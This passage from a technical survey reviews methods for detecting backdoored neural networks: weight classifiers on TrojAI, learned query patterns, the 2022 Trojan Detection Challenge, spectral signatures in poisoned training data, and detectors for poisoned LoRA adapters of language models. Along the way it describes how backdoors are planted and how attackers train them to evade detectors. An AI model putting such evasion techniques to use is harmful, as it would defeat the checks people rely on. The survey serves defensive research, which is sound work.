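3. **Sort, if necessary.** This step is mainly for models trained from random weights.
4. **Select tensors.** Train a trial classifier on each tensor alone, measure its AUC on models held back from training, and keep the best 25 tensors. Otherwise an embedding matrix with 20 million entries could crowd out a more informative tensor with 64.
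5. **Select weights.** Compute the AUC of each remaining weight as a detector on its own, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
6. **Fit a logistic regression.** This finds coefficients *w* and a constant *b* that turn the list *t* of selected values into a probability of a backdoor:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w* · *t* + *b*)</sup>)

Subtracting a reference model shifts every model's weights by the same amount, so it cannot by itself make the models easier for a linear classifier to separate. It helps when combined with normalization, because normalization then rescales the changes made by fine-tuning instead of the much larger weights of the base model.

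The logistic regression has one setting to tune, which controls how strongly it penalizes large coefficients. Huster and colleagues choose its value by repeatedly holding back 10% of the training models and checking the predictions on them.

### Results in TrojAI

TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own task. The table gives AUCs for the linear method and for ICSI's statistics. The last column gives the best result Huster and colleagues found on the public leaderboard from any other method, including methods that run the model.

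| Round and task | Linear | Linear, sorted | ICSI statistics | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | – | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
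| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | – | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18, malware detection | – | – | 0.72 | – |

These are strong results for methods that never run the model. The linear method was the same in every round, while competitors generally adapted their methods to each task. Its preparatory steps helped in round 15, where the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 without the reference model and to 0.91 without tensor selection.

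Round 13 was the main exception, with the linear method doing hardly better than guessing. Its training and test models came from different distributions and had different triggers. ICSI's statistics did better, but the team used many more features in this round, and the computation took 34 hours instead of less than one. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used trigger inversion.

The linear method can sometimes detect backdoors whose trigger was absent from its training data. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to recognize clothing, and gave the backdoored ones either a checkerboard or a faint watermark as the trigger. Classifiers trained on networks with only one of the triggers detected the other with AUCs between 0.83 and 1.0 when the weights were sorted. Without sorting, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.63.

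### When sorting helps

Huster and colleagues also tested sorting on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition with attacks designed to evade detection. Those models were trained from random weights, whereas the round 11 models were fine-tuned.

| Models | Unsorted AUC | Sorted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, small network for handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge, ResNet for 10 kinds of object | 0.71 | 1.0 |
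| Challenge, ResNet for 100 kinds of object | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Challenge, vision transformer for traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The pattern mostly fits the explanation from permutation symmetry. Sorting helps a classifier when the models it is trained on have their neurons in unrelated orders, and harms it when they already share an order, because a neuron's position then carries useful information. The size of the harm is uncertain, since the sorted method still scored 0.99 on round 11's leaderboard.

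However, three sets of models that started from random weights did not need sorting: the challenge's ResNets for 100 kinds of object and the reinforcement learning models of rounds 14 and 16. Some tensors have a fixed order. For example, a classifier's outputs always correspond to the same classes, so a trace of a backdoor in the last layer's biases would stay in place.

### How many models it takes

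The linear method generally needs about 50 training models for each architecture, though with sorting, 20 were enough for the clothing networks. Round 9 had nine combinations of language task and architecture, with only about 23 training models for each, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Huster and colleagues then added the round's test models to the training set and evaluated on a third set. With the added models, all nine classifiers had an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77.

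Training fifty models takes little compute if each one is a small image classifier. For a large language model, even one extra training run can take too much, and the examples would have to be fine-tunes or adapters. Larger models also tend to be harder for the detector to classify. However many examples there are, the detector depends on their makers having thought of the right attacks, as round 13 demonstrated.

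### An earlier finding of no difference

The high AUCs seem to contradict *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024). The survey reports that there is no significant statistical difference between the weights of clean and attacked models, and that static analysis of the weights therefore cannot directly distinguish them.

The finding comes from a much narrower experiment in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019). Ji, Liu and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights in each layer of one clean image network, VGG16, and one version of it with their own backdoor. The histograms looked almost the same. They did not train a classifier or compare larger groups of models.

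A classifier can learn to distinguish clean from backdoored models even when their weight histograms are nearly identical. Suppose a backdoor shifts each of 1,000 weights by a tenth of its normal variation between models, half of them up and half down. The histogram barely changes, and any one weight detects the backdoor with an AUC of only 0.53, barely better than chance. But a classifier that knows the direction of each shift can combine them. If the weights vary independently, the combined shift is 0.1 × √1000 ≈ 3.2 times the normal variation, which gives an AUC of 0.99. Real weights are not independent, so the gain will be smaller. The classifier has to learn the directions from labeled examples, which Ji and colleagues did not use.

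The average norms of clean and backdoored ResNets in round 11 overlapped so much that using them to tell the models apart was no better than a coin flip. Huster and colleagues had expected backdoored models to have larger norms, because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the norm of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time. The linear method, which used individual weights, separated the same kind of models with an AUC of 1.0.

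Other negative results are harder to discount because they came from trained classifiers. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) examined models that answer questions about images. Most of the backdoors required one trigger in the image and another in the question. Simple classifiers trained on histograms of the last layer's weights had average AUCs of at most 0.6. Detection was better where the backdoor worked more reliably. The test covered only one layer and one kind of feature, so the rest of the network may have held a clearer trace.

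### What a verdict contains

A trained detector outputs only the probability that a model has a backdoor, such as 0.93. It doesn't provide the trigger or any other explicit evidence, which Reese and colleagues list among the main weaknesses of weight analysis. Clang's warning about an unclosed file includes a line of code and a path that leads to it, so a programmer can check whether the warning is right. Even the last-layer rule of Fields and colleagues identifies the class that the attacker is suspected of targeting.

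One can calculate which of the linear method's 1,000 inputs raised a model's score the most, but this does not locate the backdoor. A large coefficient only means that input tended to differ between the clean and backdoored models in the training set. Once the weights are sorted, an input is a position in the sorted order, such as the 900th smallest value in a layer, and that value can come from a different neuron in every model.

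The probability can also be misleading. TrojAI's original measure was cross-entropy, where lower is better and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. In round 16, the linear method ranked the models well, with an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was also 0.69, so its probabilities were no better overall than a constant 50%. ICSI's statistics did worse in round 18, with a cross-entropy of 0.97.

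Even a well-calibrated probability depends on the share of training models that were backdoored, which is usually about half. In a public collection with 10 backdoored models among 10,000, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a slightly under 1% chance that the model is backdoored.

The main practical advantage is speed. A trained classifier can check another model with little computation, while trigger inversion needs a new search for every model. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to select suspicious models and then trigger inversion to look for evidence of a backdoor in them.

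## Meta-classifiers and litmus patterns that query the model

A meta-classifier can also ignore the weights and judge a model by its outputs. The analyst runs the suspect model on a few chosen inputs, called *queries*, and gives the outputs to the classifier, so the order and scaling of the neurons don't matter. Choosing the queries is the hard part because the analyst doesn't know the trigger. In 2019, two groups each proposed learning the queries and the classifier together from a large collection of clean and backdoored models.

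### Shadow models and jumbo learning

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). The analyst needs a small clean dataset for the suspect model's task and uses it to train many *shadow models*, half clean and half backdoored. The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the models under test. The analyst had 2% of the original training data, and the attacker had 50%.

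Since the analyst can't know which attack to expect, each backdoored shadow model gets a different random one. Xu and colleagues call this *jumbo learning*. All the attacks change an input *x* according to one formula:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · ((1 − α)*t* + α*x*)

Here *t* is the trigger pattern, *m* is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and α is the trigger's transparency. At α = 0, the trigger replaces whatever is under it. At α = 0.9, the trigger is faint, and a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a trigger pixel of brightness 1 becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. For each shadow model, the analyst draws a random mask, pattern, transparency and target class, poisons between 5% and 50% of the data, and trains the model on the result. For audio, the mask selects a stretch of time, and for text, the trigger is one or two random words.

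The next step is to find queries *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub> and classifier weights θ that minimize the total error on the shadow models:

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*C*<sub>θ</sub>(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>)), *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)

*f*<sub>*i*</sub> is a shadow model, *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if not, *C*<sub>θ</sub> is a two-layer network, and *L* is the cross-entropy loss. The queries start as random noise. Training adjusts them in the same way as θ, by computing how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. This computation uses the shadow models' weights, which the analyst has. The analyst needs only the suspect model's class probabilities for the finished queries.

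Xu and colleagues used 10 queries and 4,096 shadow models, 2,048 of each kind. For a task with ten classes, the classifier receives 100 numbers per model. Preparing a detector for handwritten-digit models took about 14 hours on one graphics card, nearly all of which went to training shadow models. Testing a suspect model then took under 3 milliseconds.

### Results in five domains

The test set included 256 clean models for each task and 256 backdoored models for each type of trigger. A local trigger covers a small part of the input, and a blended trigger is spread faintly over the whole input. No test model had exactly the same attack settings as a shadow model. The table gives the AUC of the full method and of a variant trained only on clean models.

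| Task | Trigger | Full method | Clean models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Local | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Blended | 1.00 | 0.50 or less |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Local | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Blended | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | Local | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Electricity use | Local | 0.98 | 0.94 |
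| Electricity use | Blended | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | Local | 0.89 | 0.50 or less |

The full method has an average AUC of 0.97. Its weakest result is on film reviews, where a method that examines the training data did better, with an AUC of 0.96. Testing text models also requires more access to the model. Words can't be adjusted in small steps, so the analyst tunes vectors in the embedding space and feeds them directly into the suspect model, bypassing its embedding layer.

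The clean-only variant requires no assumptions about attacks. It learns to give clean shadow models high scores and flags any model that scores low. It worked well on electricity data but failed on digits and film reviews, and Xu and colleagues don't explain why. Its queries may be part of the reason it failed on digits. The full method's queries for that task contain small local patterns, while the clean-only queries look more like digits. Digit-like inputs are a poor choice for finding a backdoor, because a backdoored model is trained to behave normally on them.

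The detector also detected several attacks that the jumbo formula doesn't cover. Its AUC on digits and photographs was between 0.89 and 1.00 for larger triggers in new shapes, such as an apple or a heart. It scored at least 0.98 when the trigger shifted every class to the next one instead of sending all inputs to a single target. It scored at least 0.92 on two attacks that retrain a finished model instead of poisoning its original training data.

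The detector did worse on architectures it hadn't been trained on. Xu and colleagues trained it on dog-versus-cat classifiers of five architectures and tested it on a sixth. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, depending on which architecture they left out. They had only 64 shadow models per architecture in this test, and they expect that more would improve the results.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

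Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, named their method after the paper strips that change color in acid. It learns *M* artificial images *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*M*</sub>, the litmus patterns, together with a classifier *h*, by minimizing

Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *L*(*h*(*g*(*f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*z*<sub>1</sub>), …, *f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*z*<sub>*M*</sub>))), *c*<sub>*n*</sub>) + λ Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *R*(*z*<sub>*m*</sub>)

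Each *f*<sub>*n*</sub> is a network from the training collection, and *c*<sub>*n*</sub> is its label, clean or backdoored. The network takes a pattern as input and outputs one raw score per class. The function *g* joins the scores for all the patterns into one list, so 10 patterns and 43 classes of traffic sign give 430 numbers. The classifier *h* is a single linear layer that turns this list into a probability that the network has a backdoor. The second sum penalizes differences between neighboring pixels, which keeps the patterns smooth, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

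The first sum is nearly the same as Xu and colleagues' objective. The main difference is in the backdoors. Kolouri and colleagues drew 20 small triggers by hand instead of sampling from a broad distribution, and each backdoor affected only one class, for example by making the network classify stop signs as speed limits. They trained up to 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, half of them backdoored. They used ten triggers in the networks for learning the patterns and the other ten in the test networks. For traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the test networks also had new pairs of affected and target classes.

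The table gives AUCs. For comparison, Kolouri and colleagues trained the same classifier on the networks' responses to random noise images and also tried a simplified form of trigger inversion.

| Dataset and network | Best result with noise | Trigger inversion | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG type | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG type | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
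| Traffic signs, VGG type | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet type | 0.58 | – | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet type | 0.61 | – | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Five patterns were nearly always as good as ten, but a single one was often too few. Noise was enough only for handwritten digits, and only when the backdoor was strong. When 1% of the training images were poisoned, detection with noise fell to almost 60%, while five litmus patterns stayed above 95%. Checking a traffic-sign network took about 20 milliseconds with litmus patterns, compared with about 30 minutes for trigger inversion.

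Kolouri and colleagues tested transfer between architectures by applying patterns learned on one fixed traffic-sign network design to 1,000 networks with random depths and widths. The patterns still worked on networks of the same type. They also worked across types, from VGG to ResNet and the reverse, but detected fewer backdoors. Detection was also clearly worse when the trigger size changed. Patterns learned from 7 × 7 triggers detected 5 × 5 ones with an AUC of 0.83, and the AUC was 0.80 in the reverse case.

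### A fixed test suite

Like the weight classifiers of Huster and colleagues, both methods learn from a population of models, but they never examine the weights of the model being checked. They are therefore a form of testing, and someone who can access a model only through an online service could apply either one, provided that the service returns scores for every class. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, comparing weight reading to static analysis of compiled programs and querying to dynamic analysis, which runs the program and observes it.

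The closest counterpart in software is a fixed test suite, since every model being tested gets the same inputs. Unlike ordinary test inputs, litmus patterns have no known correct outputs because they aren't pictures of anything, so the trained classifier uses all the responses together to assess whether they resemble those of a clean model.

The queries can miss a backdoor, just as a test suite can miss the file that the function `save` leaves open. Ten queries can reveal a backdoor only if it changes the model's output on at least one of them. Otherwise, the outputs contain no trace of it, and a better classifier won't help. An attacker who has the classifier and its fixed queries can also train a backdoored model that always passes, as Xu and colleagues found.

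Kahana and colleagues point out that querying also requires inputs and outputs to mean the same thing in every model. A detector trained on the outputs of ten-class digit networks cannot interpret the scores of a network with other classes, or with the same classes in a different order. Weight statistics do not have this requirement.

### Why a pattern can work without being the trigger

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that litmus patterns work because training turns each one into a collage of many trigger-like pieces, and a backdoored network is likely to react to one of them. Such a network has learned the trigger as a strong feature of the target class, and image networks learn to recognize small features almost wherever they appear.

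A rough calculation shows that random noise often contains partial matches to a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a 5 × 5 square of black and white pixels, which can occupy 576 positions in a 28 × 28 image. In an image of random black and white noise, an average position matches the trigger on 12 or 13 of its 25 pixels, but the best one typically matches on about 20. If the network responds partly to a partial match, its score for the target class will be slightly higher than in a clean network. This may be why noise worked so well on MNIST, where clean networks are simple and similar to one another. On harder datasets, clean networks differ more in how they respond to noise, which makes a small rise hard to detect. Optimized patterns can contain better matches and avoid features that produce different outputs across clean networks.

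*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a second effect. The paper studies *semantic backdoors*, where the trigger is a whole category of natural images instead of a patch. For example, a model might label all pictures of fruit as horses. When shown unfamiliar images unrelated to the trigger, many of the backdoored models put a large share of them into the target class, which had become the default class for unusual inputs. A litmus pattern is also an unusual input, so it might detect this kind of side effect without resembling the trigger.

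Both explanations depend on the backdoor affecting inputs that don't contain its exact trigger. An attacker can reduce this effect by also training the model to behave normally on inputs with slightly wrong triggers. Then a partial match doesn't activate the backdoor, and the queries would have to contain something very close to the real trigger to detect it.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

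The organizers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge trained their models in roughly this way. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes how they started each backdoored network from a clean one, penalized it for moving away from clean networks, and trained it to ignore incorrect triggers. The main detection track had 3,000 networks for four image datasets. Half of the networks were backdoored, and a third of the 3,000 were for training detectors. MNTD was one of the baselines.

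| Detector | Main track, AUC | Final round, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural Cleanse (trigger inversion) | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MNTD | 0.63 | 0.50 |

In another track, teams built backdoored digit networks designed to evade detection. The organizers trained MNTD on some of each team's networks and tested it on the rest. This gave MNTD examples of the exact attack it had to detect, which it would rarely have in practice, but it still did no better than chance against the winning entries. The final round used networks made with one of the winning methods. MNTD also identified a backdoor's target class with only 29% accuracy, compared with 99% for the winner.

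These results more likely came from backdoors that affected the model's outputs too little for the queries to detect than from a shortage of training models. The main track supplied about 250 models for each dataset, and Xu and colleagues had found that 256 were enough for good detection of ordinary backdoors in digit networks. The challenge doesn't show whether the training against wrong triggers or the penalty for differing from clean networks did more to hinder detection.

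The first-place teams in the main track and the final round used classifiers that read the weights directly. The main-track winners relied largely on simple statistics of each layer, but also used trigger inversion. Mazeika and colleagues found this surprising, because a network has far more weights than a query has pixels, and they suggest that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights. But the attackers in this competition had optimized against MNTD and two other detectors that run the model, not against weight statistics. The result still shows that a backdoor can be nearly undetectable with a set of learned queries and yet obvious in the weights.

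### Better queries

Later work has questioned whether queries should be learned pixel by pixel. Kahana and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, none of which involves backdoors. In one, each small network stores a picture of a garment by taking the coordinates of a point and returning the brightness there, and the task is to identify the type of garment. The classifier was right 81% of the time with 128 learned queries and 86% of the time with 128 random points. The learned queries had overfitted to the training networks, and in a similar benchmark with digits, many of them were points far outside the picture.

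Their remedy, ProbeGen, uses one shared generator *G* to produce each query *x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *G*(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>) from a short list of numbers *z*<sub>*i*</sub>. The generator is a stack of linear layers, arranged for images so that neighboring pixels are related. This restricts the queries, which raised the accuracy on garments to 88%. Simple weight statistics reached only 42%, although they do well at finding backdoors.

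The result for random queries doesn't apply directly to backdoors. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, replacing tuned queries with random ones lowered the AUC by as much as 30%, and noise performed far worse than litmus patterns on three of Kolouri and colleagues' four datasets. Almost any query gives some information about a stored picture, because the picture affects the output at every point. A backdoor affects few inputs, so finding those inputs matters more. Still, both of the 2019 methods optimize each query separately and could be overfitting in the same way.

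Berta and colleagues generate new queries for each suspect model instead of using a fixed set. In their setting, a consumer authority secretly orders a model from a training service to check whether the service inserts backdoors. The authority knows the training data and method, so it can train its own clean and backdoored models for comparison. It then searches for images that the suspect confidently assigns to a class even though they look unlike that class's training images. If the suspect's scores on these images differ too much from those of the clean models, the authority treats the suspect as backdoored. For a model that had learned to label fruit and vegetables as horses, the search produced fruit-like images for the horse class, evidence that a person can check.

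They compared the methods on 50 models, some with backdoors trained to evade their own detector. They measured performance with Youden's *J*, the share of backdoored models caught minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Their detector scored 0.72 and litmus patterns scored 0.28. Because half the models were backdoored, these scores mean that their detector classified 86% of the models correctly and litmus patterns 64%.

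Berta and colleagues note that the comparison may be unfair to litmus patterns, which they say assume the same trigger in training and testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kolouri and colleagues kept their training and test triggers separate. But the patterns had to generalize much further here, from some categories of natural images to others instead of between small patches. They were also trained on only 180 models, while nearly all the original experiments used 500 or more. Berta and colleagues' method scored 0.68 with 28 training models. However, it needs the suspect model's weights to generate the images, so unlike the 2019 methods it can't work through an online service that returns only scores.

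Two recent methods for language models also learn from a population of models, but they train an adapter instead of an input. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, and Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, each train one LoRA adapter across hundreds or thousands of fine-tunes whose hidden behaviors are known. The analyst adds the adapter to a suspect model fine-tuned from the same base model and asks it in plain English what it has learned. The analyst still has to run the suspect model, but gets a description of the behavior instead of a score.

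## Spectral signatures in training data, weight matrices and adapters

Researchers use the word *spectral* for several different methods. One searches training data for poisoned examples, another uses a network's weights to estimate how well the network was trained, and several recent ones look for backdoors in LoRA adapters. All rely on the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple parts and ranks them by strength.

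### Singular values and singular vectors

Multiplying the matrix *W* with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so *W* stretches that direction by a factor of 3. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), a factor of 1. *W* stretches every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3. The factors 3 and 1 are the *singular values* of *W*, and the two directions, scaled to length 1, are its *singular vectors*.

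Most matrices also turn the vectors they stretch, so each singular value σ<sub>*i*</sub> has an input direction *v*<sub>*i*</sub> and an output direction *u*<sub>*i*</sub>. The matrix is the sum

*W* = σ<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

Each term maps one input direction to one output direction, and a matrix with only one such term has rank 1. In the example, every entry of the first term is 1.5, and the second term has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

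The list of singular values is the matrix's *spectrum*. If one value is much larger than the rest, the matrix acts mostly along one direction. The stable rank, one of the statistics in ICSI's detector, is then close to 1. For *W* it is (9 + 1)/9 = 1.1. Another measure, *spectral entropy*, uses each singular value's share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of their total:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

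The shares in the example are 0.75 and 0.25, so *H* = 0.56. Two equal values would give 0.69, and a single nonzero value would give 0.

Singular values stay the same when a layer's neurons are in a different order, but not when someone rescales individual ReLU neurons.

### Poisoned examples in the training data

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced the term "spectral signature" for a trace in the training data. Suppose a developer has collected photographs of traffic signs from an outside source, and some of the images labelled "speed limit" actually show stop signs with a yellow square. The developer trains a network on all the data, then does the following for each label.

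1. Run the network on each of the *n* images with that label, and record its *representation* *R*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), the list of values in a late layer.
2. Subtract the average representation *R̄* from each one.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top input direction *v*, along which the images vary most.
4. Give each image the outlier score τ<sub>*i*</sub> = ((*R*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *R̄*) · *v*)<sup>2</sup>.
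5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned.

The developer then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images. The method works because the square is the network's only cue for classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Training therefore amplifies the square's signal in the late layers, which shifts the poisoned images' representations away from those of real speed limit signs in a common direction. Tran and colleagues could not detect the poisoned images from raw pixels, which vary too much for the method to work.

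They also proved how far apart the two groups must be. Let ε be the poisoned share, let μ<sub>clean</sub> and μ<sub>poisoned</sub> be the groups' average representations, and let *s* be the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. The groups separate along *v* if

‖μ<sub>clean</sub> − μ<sub>poisoned</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> ≥ 6*s*<sup>2</sup>/ε.

Here "separate" means that, for some threshold, less than a fraction ε of the clean images lie above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images lie below it. The averages of the two groups must be about 11 standard deviations apart at 5% poisoning, and about 24 at 1%. The gap must be wider when fewer images are poisoned because it adds only ε(1 − ε)‖μ<sub>clean</sub> − μ<sub>poisoned</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> to the variance along the line between the averages. If this added variance is small compared with the ordinary variation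 among images, *v* will point in a different direction.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one experiment, with airplanes labeled as birds, the averages were only about half as far apart as the condition requires, by a rough calculation from the paper's statistics. The method still removed 493 of the 500 poisoned images.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabeled images with a small mark, sometimes a single pixel. In their main results with 500, the backdoor worked on 90% to nearly 100% of triggered test images, and one round of removal left at most 7 poisoned images. After retraining, the network's error rate on triggered images was within a percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data, and it kept its accuracy of 92–93% on ordinary images. Removal was least complete in the experiment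 with the weakest backdoor, which used 250 poisoned images and succeeded 74% of the time. Removal left 57 of those images in the training set.

The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes it for models of program code. An attacker can evade it by keeping the poisoned examples close to the clean ones in the network's representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes such an attack, against which the method found no poisoned images in most test cases, even when given the class to search.

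None of this is weight-level analysis, because the network serves only to compute representations and the result is a cleaner dataset.

### Judging a layer's training from its spectrum

The singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers have a fairly sharp upper limit. Training pushes some of them well beyond it, so the spectrum of a trained layer usually has a long tail of large values. According to heavy-tailed self-regularization theory, the shape of this tail indicates how well the layer has been trained. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) tested this idea in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* using WeightWatcher, a tool that needs no training or test data.

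For each layer, WeightWatcher computes the eigenvalues λ of *W*<sup>T</sup>*W*, which are the squares of the singular values. It then fits a power law to the upper part of their histogram:

density of eigenvalues near λ ∝ λ<sup>−α</sup>

The exponent α measures how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. At α = 2, eigenvalues of a given size are four times as common as those twice as large, and at α = 4 they are sixteen times as common. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. Under the usual interpretation, given in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), layers with α between 2 and 4 are in good condition, a lower value suggests over-fitting, and a higher value suggests the layer is under-trained and still nearly random.

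This check is close to a lint rule, and it identifies the layer that may have a problem. But a backdoor is a different kind of defect. An attacker usually wants a backdoored network to be as well trained as a clean one, so there is little reason to expect its α to fall outside the normal range.

The evidence comes mostly from comparing measurements of public models' weights with the models' reported accuracy. Martin and colleagues averaged α over the layers of each model, weighting each layer by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. In a series of 19 ResNets, this average ranked about one in 18 pairs of models in the wrong order of accuracy, compared with about one in ten for the simplest measure of the weights' size. The advantage mostly disappears in the smaller series. For six VGG networks, the largest singular value explained 98% of the variation in test error, while the weighted average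 of α explained 92%. Models within such a series differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones tend to be more accurate, so a number that only tracked depth would also predict accuracy well.

The stronger argument for α is that measures of size can mislead when a model is poorly trained. Martin and colleagues found that the plain average of α was better at separating well-trained models from poorly trained ones. However, they note that their fitting procedure works very well only for exponents between 2 and 4. It is imprecise for smaller and especially larger values, which are supposed to reveal a fault.

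Like heavy tails, simple weight statistics can indicate a network's accuracy without access to data. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used them to rank small image classifiers almost perfectly, though its predictors had to learn from a large collection of trained networks.

Why the tail should matter is still uncertain. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, write that such metrics have lacked a rigorous statistical justification, and they try to supply one. Mahoney is an author of both papers, so this is not an outside assessment. They derive a score from the last layer alone, where lower is better:

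score = constant + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

For the small matrix *W* above, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, their arithmetic and geometric means are 5 and 3, and the second term is ½ ln(5/3) = 0.26, whereas equal eigenvalues would make it 0. The score therefore penalizes an uneven spectrum, and under the paper's model of trained weights, a heavier tail is better only up to a point.

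The score tracked test accuracy in image classifiers and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. But the derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, and Wilson and colleagues point out that large language models often don't, so the theory doesn't yet explain the correlation in those models.

### Why a backdoor should concentrate an adapter's spectrum

An adapter contains only what a fine-tune changed, so it has less to obscure the trace of a backdoor than a full weight matrix does. There is also reason to expect the trace to appear in the singular values. In ordinary gradient descent, each training example changes a layer's matrix by a multiple of the rank-1 matrix *gx*<sup>T</sup>, where *x* is the layer's input and *g* is the direction in which the output should move. The fine-tune's total change to the matrix is the sum of many such terms.

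The poisoned examples behind a backdoor share a trigger and a target response, so their *x* and *g* have a large common part and their terms add up. A hundred identical terms of size 1 produce one singular value of 100, instead of the hundred singular values of about 1 that terms in unrelated directions would produce.

Suppose an ordinary rank-16 adapter has 16 singular values of 1. The largest value's share of the total is 1/16, about 6%, and the spectral entropy is 2.77. If a backdoor raises one value to 5, that value's share rises to 25% and the entropy falls to 2.59.

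Training a harmless behavior can produce the same concentration. If a company teaches a model to end every reply with the company's name, or to answer every question with "yes" or "no", the training examples also share a response and could raise one singular value to 5. A fixed limit on concentration would flag the harmless adapter as well as the harmful one. To tell them apart, a detector has to learn from clean adapters, including some trained on narrow tasks, and find a difference other than concentration.

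### Detectors for adapters

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector around this idea. It computes five numbers for an adapter's change Δ*W* to a matrix:

- the largest singular value σ<sub>1</sub>
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries
- the share of σ<sub>1</sub> in the sum of all singular values
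- the spectral entropy
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is not a spectral measure

The detector does this for the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer, so it describes each adapter with 20 numbers. A logistic regression turns them into a probability. The full Δ*W* is large, but its nonzero singular values are the same as those of a 16 × 16 matrix that the analyst can calculate from *A* and *B*, so the decomposition takes little compute.

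The team trained a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each detector's calibration set had 400 clean adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets that included instructions, mathematics, code and film review classification. It also had 100 poisoned adapters, half with the rare token "cf" as the trigger and half with the phrase "Important update:". Between 1% and 5% of the training examples for the poisoned adapters were poisoned. Each detector correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones for its base model.

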